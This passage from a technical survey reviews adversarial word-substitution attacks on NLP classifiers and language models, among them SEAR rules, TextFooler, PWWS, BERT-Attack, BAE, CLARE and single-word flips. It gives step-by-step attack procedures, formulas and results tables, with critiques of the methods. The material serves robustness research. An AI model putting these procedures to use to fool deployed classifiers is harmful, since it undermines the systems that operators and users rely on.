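$$\sum_{x} \max_{r \in R} \; S(x, r(x)) \cdot \text{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

Here $r(x)$ is the sentence after applying rule $r$, and $\text{SEA}$ is 1 if the edited sentence is equivalent to the original and changes the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Each sentence counts only once, with its best-scoring rule, so a second rule that changes predictions on the same sentences adds little. The program repeatedly picks the rule that adds most to the current sum, which always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. A person then reads the chosen rules and rejects the bad ones.

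Here are some of the rules for three models. One answers questions about SQuAD paragraphs, one answers questions about photographs, and one classifies sentences from film reviews. The last column gives the share of correct predictions that became wrong.

| Task | Rule | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | ? → ?? | 3% |
| Paragraphs | What is → What's | 2% |
| Photographs | What + noun → Which + noun | 3.9% |
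| Photographs | color → colour | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | is → was | 4% |
| Film reviews | movie → film | 2% |

The paragraph model gave the length of the Rhine as 1,230 km when the question had one question mark, but as "more than 1,050,000" when it had two. The review classifier changed its rating from positive to negative when "Excellent film" became "Excellent movie". The photograph model had trouble with "which" because none of its training questions began with that word.

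These percentages are hard to interpret, as Nie (2019) points out in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a blog post from a Stanford reading group. A rule can only flip texts that it applies to. If "color → colour" has a flip rate of 2.2% and only 2.2% of the questions contain "color", the rule breaks every one of them. If half the questions contain the word, the same flip rate means that the model handles the British spelling nearly every time.

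### What people accepted

Ribeiro and colleagues gave 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or NLP about 15 minutes per task to write their own rules. They then had the same people review 20 automatic rules per task and keep up to ten they considered equivalent. The rules people wrote flipped 3.0% of correct predictions on photographs and 3.3% on film reviews, while the automatic rules they kept flipped 14.2% and 10.9%. Reviewing the automatic rules also took less time than writing new ones.

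Crowd workers and the program had closer results on single paraphrases. The workers had ten attempts to reword a text in a way that changed the prediction but kept the meaning. For questions about photographs, they succeeded in 34% of cases, and the program's top-scoring paraphrase succeeded in 36%. When workers chose from the program's five best paraphrases, they succeeded in 45%. For film reviews, the three figures were 25%, 26% and 33%.

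The experts accepted an average of 17.3 of the 20 rules for film reviews but only 8.7 of the 20 for photographs, although all of these rules had passed the automatic 90% test. The rejected rules included "on → in", which turns "What is on the background?" into a different question, and "are → is", which makes sentences ungrammatical.

At least 20 of the 26 experts accepted "is → was" for film reviews. "Ray Charles was legendary" doesn't mean quite the same as "Ray Charles is legendary", though both are praise. The experts probably judged whether the sentiment had changed. That is the right question for this task, but not the one in the paper's title. Nie notes that linguists have no precise definition of equivalence, so in practice the word means whatever the raters accepted.

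Translating back and forth also tends to keep a sentence's word order, whereas people often restructure the sentence. One worker changed "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?" In film reviews, the program's successful edits changed 9 characters on average, while the workers' changed 43. The translation models were inaccurate on long texts, so Ribeiro and colleagues worked only with sentences.

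### Finding trigger words and moving them into the text

Singh and colleagues edit one word at a time, so they can work with reviews of any length. They start with the universal trigger search of Wallace and colleagues, but restrict it to sequences with a given pattern of parts of speech. They then use the words of the resulting trigger as candidates for edits inside the review, rather than leaving the trigger at the front.

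For replacement, the pattern is usually an adjective followed by a noun, and the procedure goes like this:

1. Attach a short trigger to the start or end of every review and search for adjective-noun pairs that make the classifier's predictions worse.
2. In each review, find the adjectives that stand before a noun, such as "good" in "good thing".
3. For each of these adjectives, keep the trigger adjectives that have the same polarity and a similar embedding.
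4. Put each remaining candidate in place of the original adjective and keep those that change the prediction.
5. Use BERT to discard candidates that don't fit the sentence.

The word list is universal in that one search over the whole dataset produces it, but the edits vary from text to text. For example, a review about "good reception" and one about "additional sound" get different replacements.

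A word that misleads the classifier at the front of a review may not mislead it in the middle of a sentence. But the model in this experiment was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans a text for informative phrases of one to four words and usually responds to a phrase in much the same way wherever it occurs. It is therefore reasonable to try moving the words, and step 4 tests each candidate in its new place.

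### The three filters

The polarity filter requires the two adjectives to be both positive, both negative or both neutral. It's needed because the similarity filter can't check this. Singh and colleagues measure similarity with GloVe embeddings, which come from counts of which words occur near each other. "Good" and "bad" occur near many of the same words, so their embeddings tend to be close.

The similarity filter computes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

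$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter requires more than 0.45, which allows an angle of up to 63 degrees. This limit is loose enough that the candidates for "good" in "good thing" include "nice", "great" and "fantastic", but also "healthy", "free", "certain" and "impressed".

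For the last filter, the program hides the adjective and has BERT predict the missing word. A candidate passes if BERT gives it a probability above 0.001. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give each token a probability of about 0.00003. The threshold is about 30 times higher, but in principle hundreds of words could pass it in the same sentence.

The sentence "I bought these to have additional sound outside" comes from the review that begins "Sound stinks". The polarity and similarity filters leave 16 candidates to replace "additional": several, numerous, full, possible, extensive, many, related, total, extra, few, able, potential, various, likely, individual and specific. Only a handful of these could work here, and "few" is closer to the opposite of "additional".

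Four of the candidates change the CNN's prediction. BERT gives them these probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| many | 0.00004 | rejected |
| total | 0.00005 | rejected |
| full | 0.00021 | rejected |
| extra | 0.01442 | kept |

The filters worked in this case. Only "extra" passed them, and "I bought these to have extra sound outside" means the same as the original.

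BERT is mostly responsible for this result, since the other two filters had passed "many sound" and "total sound". But the BERT filter can't preserve the meaning by itself, because BERT receives the sentence with a gap in it and no information about the original word. In "The only ___ thing about these is that it's easy to set up", "bad" fits the gap about as well as "good" does. BERT only checks that the new sentence is plausible, so the other filters have to check that it still means the same thing.

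### A wrong sign in the formula

Singh and colleagues describe step 1 as a search for words that increase the classifier's loss. Their formula for choosing the next trigger word is

$$\underset{\mathbf{e}_{i+1} \in V}{\arg\min} \; \left[\mathbf{e}_{i+1} - \mathbf{e}_i\right] \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} L$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of the current word, $V$ is the vocabulary and $L$ is the loss on the review's original label. The product estimates how much the loss would rise, so minimising it picks the word that lowers the loss most. That word would make the classifier better.

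Suppose the reviews are negative, and the estimates are +0.8 for "fantastic" and −0.3 for "dreadful". The method should choose "fantastic", but the printed formula chooses "dreadful", which makes the classifier more certain that a negative review is negative.

Wallace and colleagues also use an arg min, but their loss is for the wrong label that they want the model to give. Singh and colleagues seem to have kept the arg min but replaced that label with the original one. Either maximising the loss on the original label or minimising the loss on the opposite label would fix the formula.

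Both corrections rank the candidates in the same order for a single review with two possible labels, but they can rank them differently over a batch. A review has weight $1-p$ in the gradient of the original-label loss and weight $p$ in the gradient of the opposite-label loss, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. For example, a review with $p = 0.95$ has weight 0.05 in the first gradient and 0.95 in the second. Minimising the opposite-label loss therefore gives more weight to correct, confident predictions, which are the ones an attack has to overturn.

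This is probably a misprint, since the text repeatedly says that the loss should rise. But the results can't confirm this. Step 4 keeps any candidate that changes a prediction, so even a badly chosen word list would produce some successful edits.

### Inserting an adverb

For insertion, the search looks for adverb-adjective pairs. If the trigger's adjective is similar enough to an adjective in the review, the program inserts the trigger's adverb before the review's adjective. In one angry review of Sony discs, the reviewer asks why nobody sells trustworthy products anymore. Changing "trustworthy" to "highly trustworthy" lowered the probability of a negative label from 0.91 to 0.48.

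The polarity and similarity filters do much less to preserve meaning in insertion than in replacement. They compare the trigger's adjective with the review's adjective, but insertion adds only the trigger's adverb to the text, and there is no original adverb to compare it with. Only the BERT filter can reject the adverb, and it checks whether the word fits the sentence rather than whether the meaning stays the same.

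### Results on Amazon reviews

Singh and colleagues tested these edits on about 37,000 reviews of electronics, half of them positive. The CNN had a clean accuracy of 90.1%.

| Edit | CNN accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.1% |
| Replace an adjective before a noun | 86.2% |
| Replace a noun after an adjective | 87.2% |
| Replace an adjective after an adverb | 87.6% |
| Replace an adverb before an adjective | 87.9% |
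| Replace a verb paired with a noun | 88.7% |
| Replace a noun paired with a verb | 89.2% |
| Insert an adverb before an adjective | 87.2% |
| Insert an adjective after an adverb | 86.2% |

The strongest edits lowered the CNN's accuracy by 3.9 points. If the attack edited only reviews that the CNN had classified correctly, about 4% of its correct predictions changed. This effect is far smaller than that of the attacks in the last section, some of which left accuracy on one class below 10%. But a single adjective is a small part of a product review, and a good classifier should hardly ever change its prediction because of one.

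Singh and colleagues also took rules from the CNN's replacements, such as "good → fantastic" before any noun, and tested how well they transfer to an LSTM and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table shows accuracy by the number of words changed, with the CNN's white-box results for comparison.

| Words changed | CNN | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
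| 1 | 87.4% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.9% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 88.4% |

DistilBERT lost only 1 point after one change, while the LSTM lost 3. After three changes, DistilBERT had lost 4.6 points, slightly more than either of the other models. Singh and colleagues suggest that a transformer is less sensitive to a single word because it processes each word in context. They didn't test this explanation, though it may be right. Three edits are also more likely than one to change a review's meaning.

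The transfer figures may be too high for new reviews, because Singh and colleagues tested the rules on the same dataset in which they had found them. Other models may also be nearly undecided on the reviews where the CNN was, and changing one word is most likely to change the prediction on such reviews. Nie's objection also applies, because the table doesn't show how many reviews contained a pair that at least one rule could change.

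### Do these edits keep the meaning?

Singh and colleagues describe their edits as semantic-preserving. Their own examples are a fair test of that, and several of them fail.

One of the paper's five printed rules is "first → second" before a noun. Both words are neutral, their embeddings are probably very similar, and either word fits in almost any sentence that contains the other, so the rule can pass all three filters. But "My first pair broke within a week" and "My second pair broke within a week" report different facts. The sentiment label stays the same because both are complaints. The paper says that its results extend easily to other tasks, but this is plainly untrue for this rule, because in question answering, swapping "first" for "second" in "Who was the first president?" changes the correct answer.

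In one example of insertion, a reviewer's description of a satellite navigation device changes from "not beneficial" to "not enormously beneficial". The reviewer originally denies any benefit, while the edited version suggests some. Inserting an adverb that strengthens the adjective weakens the criticism when "not" comes first, and the filters don't account for the "not". The edit lowered the probability of a negative label from 0.76 to 0.35.

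The CNN was still wrong to classify the review as positive, because the rest of it complains about missing basic services and gives the product a rating of zero. So the example reveals a real weakness in the model, even though the edit shifted the meaning in the same direction as the prediction.

Replacing "good" with "fantastic" causes a similar problem. One reviewer writes that "selection of a station to listen to with good reception is difficult". The replacement makes this complaint milder, because good reception may still be easy to get when only fantastic reception is difficult. Again, the review contains enough other complaints to keep its label negative.

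In these examples the edits keep the label better than the meaning. The label stays the same mainly because the reviews are long and repeat the same opinion in several ways. The filters would offer less protection in a one-sentence review. Singh and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the edited reviews, so it is unknown how often the label changes across the whole test set.

### Would random edits do as well?

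The paper also covers only one dataset and gives no error bars. With 37,000 reviews, the sampling error of an accuracy near 90% is only about 0.2 points, so the drops are too large to be due to chance in the choice of reviews. Error bars over several training runs would be more useful, since a second CNN trained the same way might react to different words.

The most serious problem is the lack of a random baseline. The program tries many candidates on each review and keeps whichever changes the prediction. Random adjectives that passed the same filters would also cause some errors, so without testing them, nobody can tell what the gradient search contributed.

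In a follow-up from the same group at Wells Fargo, *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models*, Singh, Jindal and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers that sort complaints to a US consumer-protection agency into four product categories. They replaced words with their nearest neighbours in an embedding space and compared several ways of choosing which words to replace. Changing 20% of the words lowered a CNN's accuracy from 87% to 83% when they chose the words at random, and to 72% when they used the gradient. The accuracy of a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, fell from 88% to 86% with random words and to 65% with words chosen by their weight in the model.

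So it matters a lot which words an attack changes. The 2020 method, however, chose the places to edit by part of speech and used the gradient to find the new words. The follow-up leaves open whether trigger adjectives from a gradient search work better than other adjectives.

It also showed that BERT can make an attack stronger. With 30% of the words open to change, the CNN's accuracy was 68% without a filter and 61% with BERT. This is surprising, because a filter leaves fewer edits to choose from and should therefore weaken an attack. BERT probably wasn't working as a filter here. Singh, Jindal and colleagues used it to pick the most probable word from the candidates, whereas without it the program seems to have taken the nearest neighbour. The most probable word can be further from the original than the nearest neighbour is. If so, BERT made the edited text more fluent but moved it further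 from what the customer had written.

The choice of embeddings also mattered. The same attack left the CNN at 77% instead of 68% when the embeddings were trained on the complaints. Neighbours from a general-purpose embedding more often come from outside the subject, and when the task is to sort complaints by product, such a word could change the correct category. The follow-up has no human ratings either.

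### Asking a language model for the edit

Testers can now have a language model write the replacement. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) did this for synonym replacement and many other edits. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, models from 2023 and 2024, on four tasks that included sentiment and question answering. They didn't need correct labels, because they only compared each model's output before and after the edit.

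Replacing words with synonyms changed the output in 19% of tests, and inserting words changed it in 17%. These rates aren't comparable with the accuracy drops on Amazon reviews, because they include changes to answers that were already wrong. They also include false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 937 failures by hand, across all their kinds of edit, and found that about 60% were real. Most of the false alarms came from limits of the method, and having a language model write the edits didn't remove them.

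Unlike Singh and colleagues, Cho and colleagues expect emphatic adverbs such as "highly" or "really" to make the sentiment stronger, and count a failure if they don't. 14% of tests failed. This expectation is more accurate than assuming that the adverb changes nothing, but it would still be wrong for "not enormously beneficial".

Rules based on parts of speech are still in use. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) makes small edits to questions to find out whether they are ambiguous. It replaces verbs, nouns and adjectives with synonyms from WordNet, using rules it calls "semantics-blind". One of its examples turns "Who won the game?" into "Who prevailed the game?" Another tool, *perturber* (2026), chooses WordNet synonyms that match the word's sense in context. That should prevent some bad swaps, but not this one, because "prevail" has the right sense but can't take an object. A check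 like the BERT filter might catch the error.

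## How are words chosen and replaced in a single text?

A rule such as "good → fantastic" makes the same edit in every text that contains "good". An attacker can instead choose edits for a single text, deciding which words to replace and what to replace them with. There are too many combinations to try them all. If a review has 200 words and each has 50 possible replacements, 10,000 versions differ from the original in one word, and about 50 million differ in two.

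### Which words to edit

Black-box attacks usually start by measuring how much each word matters to the classifier. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i})$$

Here $F_Y(X)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word.

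Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to "positive" for the film review "Slow start, superb ending", which is positive on balance. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| start | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| superb | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| ending | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The attack would start with "superb" and leave "slow" until last, because the classifier is more confident without it.

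Deleting "superb" also changes the predicted label. In such cases, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. This can change the order of the words when there are three or more labels. With two labels, it only doubles the score, and the order stays the same because the words that change the label already have the largest falls in the original label's probability.

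Deleting a word leaves odd texts such as "Slow start, ending". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces the word with a mask token instead, so the input still shows that something is missing. Both methods underrate words with similar meanings. In "a superb, brilliant film", removing either adjective leaves the other to express the opinion, so both may look unimportant. A tester with white-box access can use the gradient to rank words without deleting any.

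A high score means that removing the word does damage. It doesn't mean that an acceptable replacement will. PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, deals with this by looking at the replacements before it settles the order. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct label most, then ranks the words by

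$$H_i = \text{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

where $S_i$ is the fall in probability when the program sets word $i$ to "unknown", and $\Delta P_i$ is the fall when it swaps in the best synonym. The softmax turns the values of $S$ into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the best synonym for "superb" is "brilliant", which lowers the probability by only 0.02, while changing "ending" to "finish" lowers it by 0.25. With the importance scores above as $S$, the weights are 0.36 for "superb" and 0.23 for "ending". The final scores are 0.007 and 0.058, so PWWS edits "ending" first. The synonym's effect usually matters more than the weight. Since $S$ lies between −1 and 1, no weight can be more than about 7.4 times another, but one synonym can easily lower the probability a hundred times as much as another.

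Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking matters by choosing words at random instead and editing the same share of each text. On short film reviews, their BERT classifier's accuracy was 68.3% when words were chosen at random and 11.5% when they were chosen by ranking. On news articles, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%.

Li, Ma and colleagues found a smaller effect on MultiNLI, an inference dataset with more varied texts than SNLI. BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% when the attack edited the most important words first, to 20.2% with a random order, and to 27.2% when it started with the least important words. Even the worst order caused about three quarters of the drop seen with the best order, probably because this experiment didn't fix the number of edits. The attack changed 8.8% of the words with the best order and 15.0% with the worst.

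Ren and colleagues' results fit that explanation. On IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews, replacing words in reading order cut a CNN's accuracy to 10.0%, close to the 5.5% under PWWS. But it changed 15.1% of the words, compared with 3.8% for PWWS. A good ranking mainly reduces the number of edits, so an attack with no limit on edits can work without one.

### What to put in their place

PWWS takes its candidate replacements from WordNet, which lists synonyms without regard to the sentence around them. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a fan writes that a film was "funny as hell", and the attack changes "funny" to "laughable". The classifier goes from 97% confident that the review is positive to 75% confident that it's negative. The rest of the review still makes it clear that the fan liked the film, but "laughable" is usually an insult.

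PWWS also swaps the names of people, places and organisations. It picks a common name of the same type that never occurs in training texts with the correct label. Ren and colleagues call this a slight change of meaning, which is fair for film reviews but much less fair for news articles that the model has to sort by topic. If the attack turns a story about Microsoft into one about Real Madrid (a made-up example), "sports" is a reasonable label for the edited text.

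A wider source of candidates is the neighbourhood of a word in an embedding space. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used it in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, and TextFooler does too. To avoid pairs such as "good" and "bad", both attacks use a set of embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. For each word, TextFooler then goes through these steps:

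1. Take up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
2. Discard those with a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if a sentence encoder (a network that turns a whole text into one embedding) rates the result as too different.
4. If any candidate changes the prediction, use the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop.
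5. Otherwise use the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and move on to the next word.

Sometimes the result is good English, as when "contrived situations" becomes "engineered circumstances". But Jin and colleagues report "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where the original verb was "shows". An embedding has one position per word, so it can't separate the senses of "show". The sentence encoder filters out some of the worst swaps. Without it, the attack changed "very expressive" faces to "very diction", while with it the attack chose "very affective", which is only slightly better.

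A masked language model can take the rest of the sentence into account when choosing a replacement. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and has BERT fill the gap. A word that fits the gap can still reverse the meaning, so BAE also filters candidates by part of speech and sentence similarity.

BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place and uses words that have a high probability at that position according to BERT, so the candidates depend on the original word. This also takes less computation, because one run of BERT gives candidates for every position. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. Li, Ma and colleagues admit that some of the remaining candidates are antonyms or unrelated to the original word.

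In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests, BAE, which replaces words with BERT's suggestions, was less effective than TextFooler against a classifier built on BERT. On short film reviews, BAE left the classifier at 44.1% accuracy, while TextFooler left it at 30.7%. Against an LSTM, BAE did slightly better than TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that a classifier built on BERT represents BERT's suggestions much like the words they replace. That can't be the full explanation, since BERT-Attack also takes its replacements from BERT and does beat TextFooler against a BERT classifier. BAE and BERT-Attack filter candidates differently, and this may matter more than where the words come from.

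Some attacks misspell a word instead of replacing it with another. Ebrahimi and colleagues use gradients to choose which characters to flip. DeepWordBug ranks the words by importance and then swaps or deletes random characters in the top ones, within a limit on the number of changes. To a model with a fixed vocabulary, "suberb" (for "superb") is an unknown word, so the typo works like a deletion, which is what the importance score measures. Typos often preserve meaning better than synonyms do, because people can usually guess the intended word. Real users also make typos often. But a spell checker often corrects them before the text reaches the classifier, which weakens the attack.

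### What the search costs

TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS are greedy methods, which replace one word, keep the change and go on to the next. Ranking the words in a 43-word text takes about 43 queries, and each word that TextFooler then tries to replace takes up to 50 more. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler used between two and eight queries in total per word of text.

A greedy search never undoes an edit, so it can miss pairs of swaps that only work together. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic search instead. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes how this kind of search works. The program keeps a population of edited texts and gives each a fitness score, which is higher if the text misleads the model and stays close to the original. It picks the fitter texts, combines parts of one with parts of another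 (crossover), makes a few random edits to the results (mutation), and repeats the process with the new population. If the population has 60 texts and the search runs for 20 rounds, scoring them all takes 1,200 queries.

Li, Ma and colleagues compared the three attacks on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 test texts per dataset, but they tested the genetic attack on only 50 texts each from IMDB and the fake-news dataset. The last column shows the average number of queries per text.

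| Texts | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (215 words on average) | BERT-Attack | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | Genetic | – | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| AG News (43 words) | BERT-Attack | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
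| AG News | Genetic | – | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| Fake news (885 words) | BERT-Attack | 97.8% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
| Fake news | TextFooler | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Fake news | Genetic | – | 58.3% | 1.1% | 28,508 |

BERT-Attack beats TextFooler in every column, though the gap in accuracy is small. On AG News, a set of short news articles in four topics, TextFooler changes about nine words out of 43, which is hard to call a small edit. On IMDB, BERT-Attack changes nine or ten words out of 215.

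The genetic attack needed six to ten times as many queries as TextFooler and left models with far more of their accuracy. It took 43 minutes per IMDB review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 16 seconds for BERT-Attack.

This doesn't prove that genetic search is a worse search method. The genetic attack has its own constraints, including a cap on the share of words changed, and it changed fewer words than TextFooler on all three datasets. The 45.7% on IMDB could easily be off by ten points because it is based on only 50 texts. Against an LSTM on IMDB, which is an easier target, Jin and colleagues cite a success rate of 97.0% for the genetic attack, close to TextFooler's 99.7%. A fair comparison would give every search method the same candidates or the same number of queries, as *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) did in its benchmark of greedy, beam and population-based searches.

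### Replacing, inserting and merging in one search

All of these attacks can replace words, but only BAE can also insert them, and then only next to a word that it has picked out as important. CLARE can replace, insert or merge at any point in the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*. It is a black-box attack, and a small version of RoBERTa supplies the words:

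1. At each position, make three masked versions of the text. One hides the word there (replace), one adds a gap after it (insert), and one hides the word and its right-hand neighbour behind a single gap (merge).
2. Have RoBERTa propose words for each gap, and keep those that are probable enough and leave the text similar enough to the original.
3. Try the remaining candidates on the classifier, and for each gap keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most.
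4. At each position, keep only the best of the three edits.
5. Apply the edits to the text, most damaging first, until the prediction changes or the attack reaches its limit.

If $\tilde{x}$ is a text with a gap in it and $\tilde{x}_z$ is the same text with the word $z$ in the gap, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{ z : p_{\text{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k, \; \text{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell \}, \qquad z^* = \underset{z \in \mathcal{Z}}{\arg\min} \; p_f(y \mid \tilde{x}_z)$$

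where $p_{\text{MLM}}$ is RoBERTa's probability for the word, $p_f$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label $y$, and $k$ and $\ell$ are thresholds that the attacker sets.

Like PWWS, CLARE takes the new word into account when it ranks edits, so it doesn't waste its first edit on an important word with no harmful replacement. But with 20 candidates per gap, a 46-word article could need up to 2,760 queries before the first edit. CLARE also scores all the edits on the original text, so after two or three edits the remaining scores may no longer be accurate.

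One AG News article says Sprint is in talks about "using a network the chipmaker is building to deliver live television". CLARE merges "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm", the company's name, and replaces "live" with "cable". The classifier's prediction then changes from science and technology to business. TextFooler's version of the same passage includes "the chipmaker is consolidation to doing viva television".

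Some of CLARE's edits are less harmless, because inserting a word can change a fact even when all the original words stay in place. In one inference example, a girl tries out a spell "but nothing happened", and CLARE changes this to "nothing unexpected happened", so the spell may have worked just as she expected.

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 AG News articles, using one type of edit at a time. The target was a BERT classifier that was 95.0% accurate on unedited text.

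| Edits allowed | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% |
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% |
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% |

Insertion and replacement did about equally well, since the 1.4-point gap between them is too small to mean much with 1,000 articles. Merging came last, partly because Li, Zhang and colleagues allowed it only within noun phrases to keep the grammar intact. Using all three together beat the best single method by 11 points and changed fewer words.

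In Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments, insertion lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy more than replacement did on all seven datasets. On Amazon reviews, accuracy fell from 96% to 36% with replacements, to 20% with insertions, and to 11% when the attack could use either at each word.

Insertion's advantage over replacement may come partly from the filters. BAE requires a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word but doesn't require this of an insertion. An insertion also keeps all the original words, so it passes a similarity test more easily, even if it changes the meaning. In their tests of BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan found that texts with both replacements and insertions got higher similarity scores than texts with replacements only, but human raters found them less natural.

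BAE turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT labelled the new sentence negative, although none of the edits makes it less positive.

The strictness of the filters strongly affects the results. When Li, Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the new word be probable according to RoBERTa, CLARE's success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but the texts became much less fluent. Results for the same attack also differ between papers. For TextFooler against BERT on AG News, Jin and colleagues' figures imply a success rate of 87%, while Li, Zhang and colleagues report 56.1%. The edited texts in Li, Zhang and colleagues' test were closer to the originals (an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.57), so a stricter similarity limit probably explains much of the gap.

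### How many texts can one word flip?

Many successful attacks need only one edit. In *Single Word Change Is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025) found that, for a BERT classifier of short film reviews, 49% of TextFooler's successful texts and 66% of CLARE's differed from the original by only one word. The same words also recurred. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly caused business news to be classified as technology news.

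So they turned the question round and asked how many texts a given word can flip. They call this the word's single-word flip capability:

$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\text{number of texts that } w \text{ can flip by replacing one word}}{\text{number of texts that the model classifies correctly}}$$

The word may go in any position, and one position that changes the prediction is enough. If "online" can flip 30 of 100 correctly classified articles, its $\kappa$ is 30%. Averaging over the whole vocabulary $V$ gives a robustness score for the classifier:

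$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

This is the share of all text-word pairs in which the word can't change the prediction, wherever it goes.

Xu and colleagues measured $\kappa$ for two BERT classifiers by trying every word of the vocabulary in every position. This took 197 GPU hours for AG News and 115 for film reviews.

| | AG News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of words can flip at least | 6.5% of texts | 12.4% of texts |
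| The top 0.1% of words can flip at least | 38.7% of texts | 49.4% of texts |
| Robustness $\rho$ | 90.9% | 83.8% |

Almost any word can flip one film review in eight, but this is less alarming than it looks, because $\kappa$ ignores grammar and meaning, and replacing a word also removes the old one. When "The film is superb" becomes "The film is table", the reason for calling it positive is gone. Some texts will depend on a single word like this, and nearly any replacement will flip them. This seems to account for much of the result. By the formula for $\rho$, the average word flips 9.1% of the news articles, not far above the 6.5% that almost every word can flip.

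Removing a key word can't explain why the top 0.1% of words are so much more effective than the rest. These words are close to being universal triggers, except that the attacker can choose a different position in each text. They can still flip predictions for legitimate reasons, as "terrible" would in a film review.

An attack that tried only the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$, one at a time, succeeded on 82.7% of news articles and 93.5% of film reviews. For this attack, Xu and colleagues required a sentence-encoder similarity score above 0.8 between the edited text and the original. Human annotators judged that 87% of the edited news articles and 93% of the edited reviews kept their labels.

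Brute force is too slow for routine use, so Xu and colleagues also give a faster method. It masks each position in turn, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of putting each vocabulary word there, tests the most promising words on the model and stops after a long run of failures. Because it misses some flips, it makes classifiers look a little more robust than they are. Its estimates of $\rho$ were 91.5% for news and 86.4% for film reviews. The method also needs white-box access, though an insider could compute the list of words once and pass it to people without that access.

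### Word edits on large language models

TextFooler and similar methods rely on the probability of the correct label to measure whether each edit brings the model closer to an error. A chatbot that returns only text doesn't provide this probability, and hundreds of queries per text cost much more with a large model than with a small classifier.

A simpler method is to edit the text without searching for the most damaging words, then compare the model's outputs before and after the edit. Cho and colleagues used this method in their synonym tests.

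*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) also uses random edits. It tests four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In separate runs, it replaces characters, tokens or whole words with random ones, each with the same probability $p$, or swaps selected words for WordNet synonyms.

Testing both random words and synonyms provides the baseline that the Amazon-review experiments lacked. If synonyms disturb a model almost as much as random words do, the loss of meaning can't be the main cause. Comparing character edits with word edits requires care, because the same $p$ does far more damage to the text when applied to characters. At $p = 5\%$, random word edits affect one word in 20, but random character edits affect 23% of five-letter words.

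These are small models, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the results may not hold for the much larger models people use today. Random edits are also a mild test, as Jin and colleagues' random baseline showed for BERT, so a language model that handles random synonyms well could still fail on well-chosen ones.

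## What happens when irrelevant text is added?

If an added sentence is irrelevant to the question, the model still has all the information it needs and only has to ignore the addition. The edit therefore tests whether a model can distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text.

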